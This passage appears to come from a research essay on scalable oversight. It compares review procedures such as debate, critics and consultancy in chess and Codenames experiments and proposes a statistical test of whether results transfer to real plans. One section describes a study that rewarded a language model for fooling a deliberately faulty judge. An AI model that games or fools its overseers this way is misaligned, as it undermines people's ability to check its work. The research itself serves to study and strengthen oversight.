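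Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants who had AI advice, and two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that group. Reviewers in many fields can research a question themselves in a way that chess novices can't. Ten people are too few to show that the advice was useless. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), also warns that its negative results apply only to the simple procedures it tested.

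In another respect, chess may be the more realistic test. An earlier experiment found that people working with a language model outperformed either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that participants had answered the questions they knew and followed the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people have knowledge the model lacks, and its advantage shrinks as models improve. A novice has almost no chess knowledge that a strong engine lacks, so the novice has to succeed in some other way.

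Hearing the opposing case has fairly consistently helped judges across tasks, mainly by helping them reject wrong advice. Kenton and colleagues found this with machine judges when the advisers chose which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a critic came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. In a separate experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people, those who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the system was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. These results suggest that debate will raise the detection rate in chess. The effect on the false-alarm rate is harder to predict, because Kenton's judges also did somewhat worse when the adviser was right, while Elasky's did not.

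### What a procedure has to correct

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* argues that anyone who expects an oversight result to generalise should say which weakness in the judge the procedure corrects, and why it would also correct it in the real task. Its experiment used a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to the good words on a list and away from the bad ones. A language model gave the clues, and a simple program judged them. The experimenters built specific faults into the judge and rewarded the model for fooling it.

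A negligent judge ignored two of the four bad words. It was right 67% of the time when the model only defended its own clue, and 91% of the time when a critic could name a bad word that the partner might choose. A biased judge considered all four bad words but underestimated the danger of two. Its accuracy was 65% with or without the critic.

A critic probably helps in chess as it does in Codenames, by pointing out a reply that the judge has overlooked. If so, the procedure should transfer best to plans that reviewers misjudge because they overlook something. It may do little for a reviewer of a draft law who has noticed every consequence but gives too much weight to one of them.

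### A test of transfer

A more direct approach is to rank several review procedures by how well they work in games, rank them again on plans whose results become known later, and compare the two rankings. The studies described so far suggest eight candidates:

- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with reasons
- a warning that the decision is critical, without a recommendation
- consultancy, with questions from the judge
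- debate between advisers with assigned sides
- a proposer and a critic who may agree or disagree
- two advisers who try to resolve their disagreement
- the recommendation with a few fact checks

The judges should be people, since machine judges have responded differently from people to the same debates. The games and the open-world tasks should roughly match in the share of flawed advice and in how accurate the judge and the adviser are when each works alone. Otherwise, the rankings might differ only because one task was harder.

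Simulated engineering is a natural first step beyond games. In the bridge-building task that Miller and colleagues suggested, the judge would look for the cheapest design that survived a given stress, and the simulation would provide the correct answer within minutes. But like a game, a simulation has fixed rules and a single goal, so success there would be only modest evidence about open-world plans.

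Forecasts of real events are less like a game, but the experimenter has to wait for the results. Using research ideas that someone has already tested avoids the wait. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI papers and recorded which idea in each pair had worked better. A system they trained for the task picked the better idea 77% of the time. On a subset of 45 pairs, the system was right 64.4% of the time, and the majority vote of five experts 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, but it suggests that the system could serve as the adviser and experts who hadn't read the papers could serve as judges. The experimenter could plant flaws by reversing some of the system's recommendations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides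 another large set of idea pairs with known results.

Expert ratings of untested plans would be a poor substitute for results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by people or by a language model, spending an average of 103 hours each. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher beforehand. Afterward, overall quality ratings fell by 2.0 points out of 10 for the model's ideas and by 0.6 for the human ideas, so the human ideas were rated higher, though not significantly. Ratings before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases.

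The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For eight procedures it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 84.

ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. It must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 22. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, ρ would reach 0.74 only about 30% of the time, so a lower value would not show that transfer had failed.

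Noise in the rankings would lower the correlation further. With 1,000 judgments per procedure, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of three percentage points, and procedures that differ by less than that could easily change places. Eight procedures in two settings would then need 16,000 judgments, or 2,400 hours at nine minutes each, which is about the time Wen's experts spent on a pair. The experimenter should also split the chess judgments in half and rank the procedures on each half. If the two rankings disagree, the experimenter can't learn much by comparing chess with other plans.

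A significant correlation also wouldn't guarantee that the best procedure in games was a good choice elsewhere. That procedure could fall to fifth place while the next four each moved up one, and ρ would still be 0.76. The same procedure can also be best everywhere when the correlation is low. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares five ways of predicting how capable language models are in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. Judging in pairs had the lowest error in all four fields, but the rankings of the five methods correlated at only 0.1 between coding and cybersecurity, and at no more than 0.7 between any two fields. The experimenter should therefore report the correlation along with how much accuracy reviewers would lose by adopting the procedure that won in games instead of the one that worked best on their own plans.
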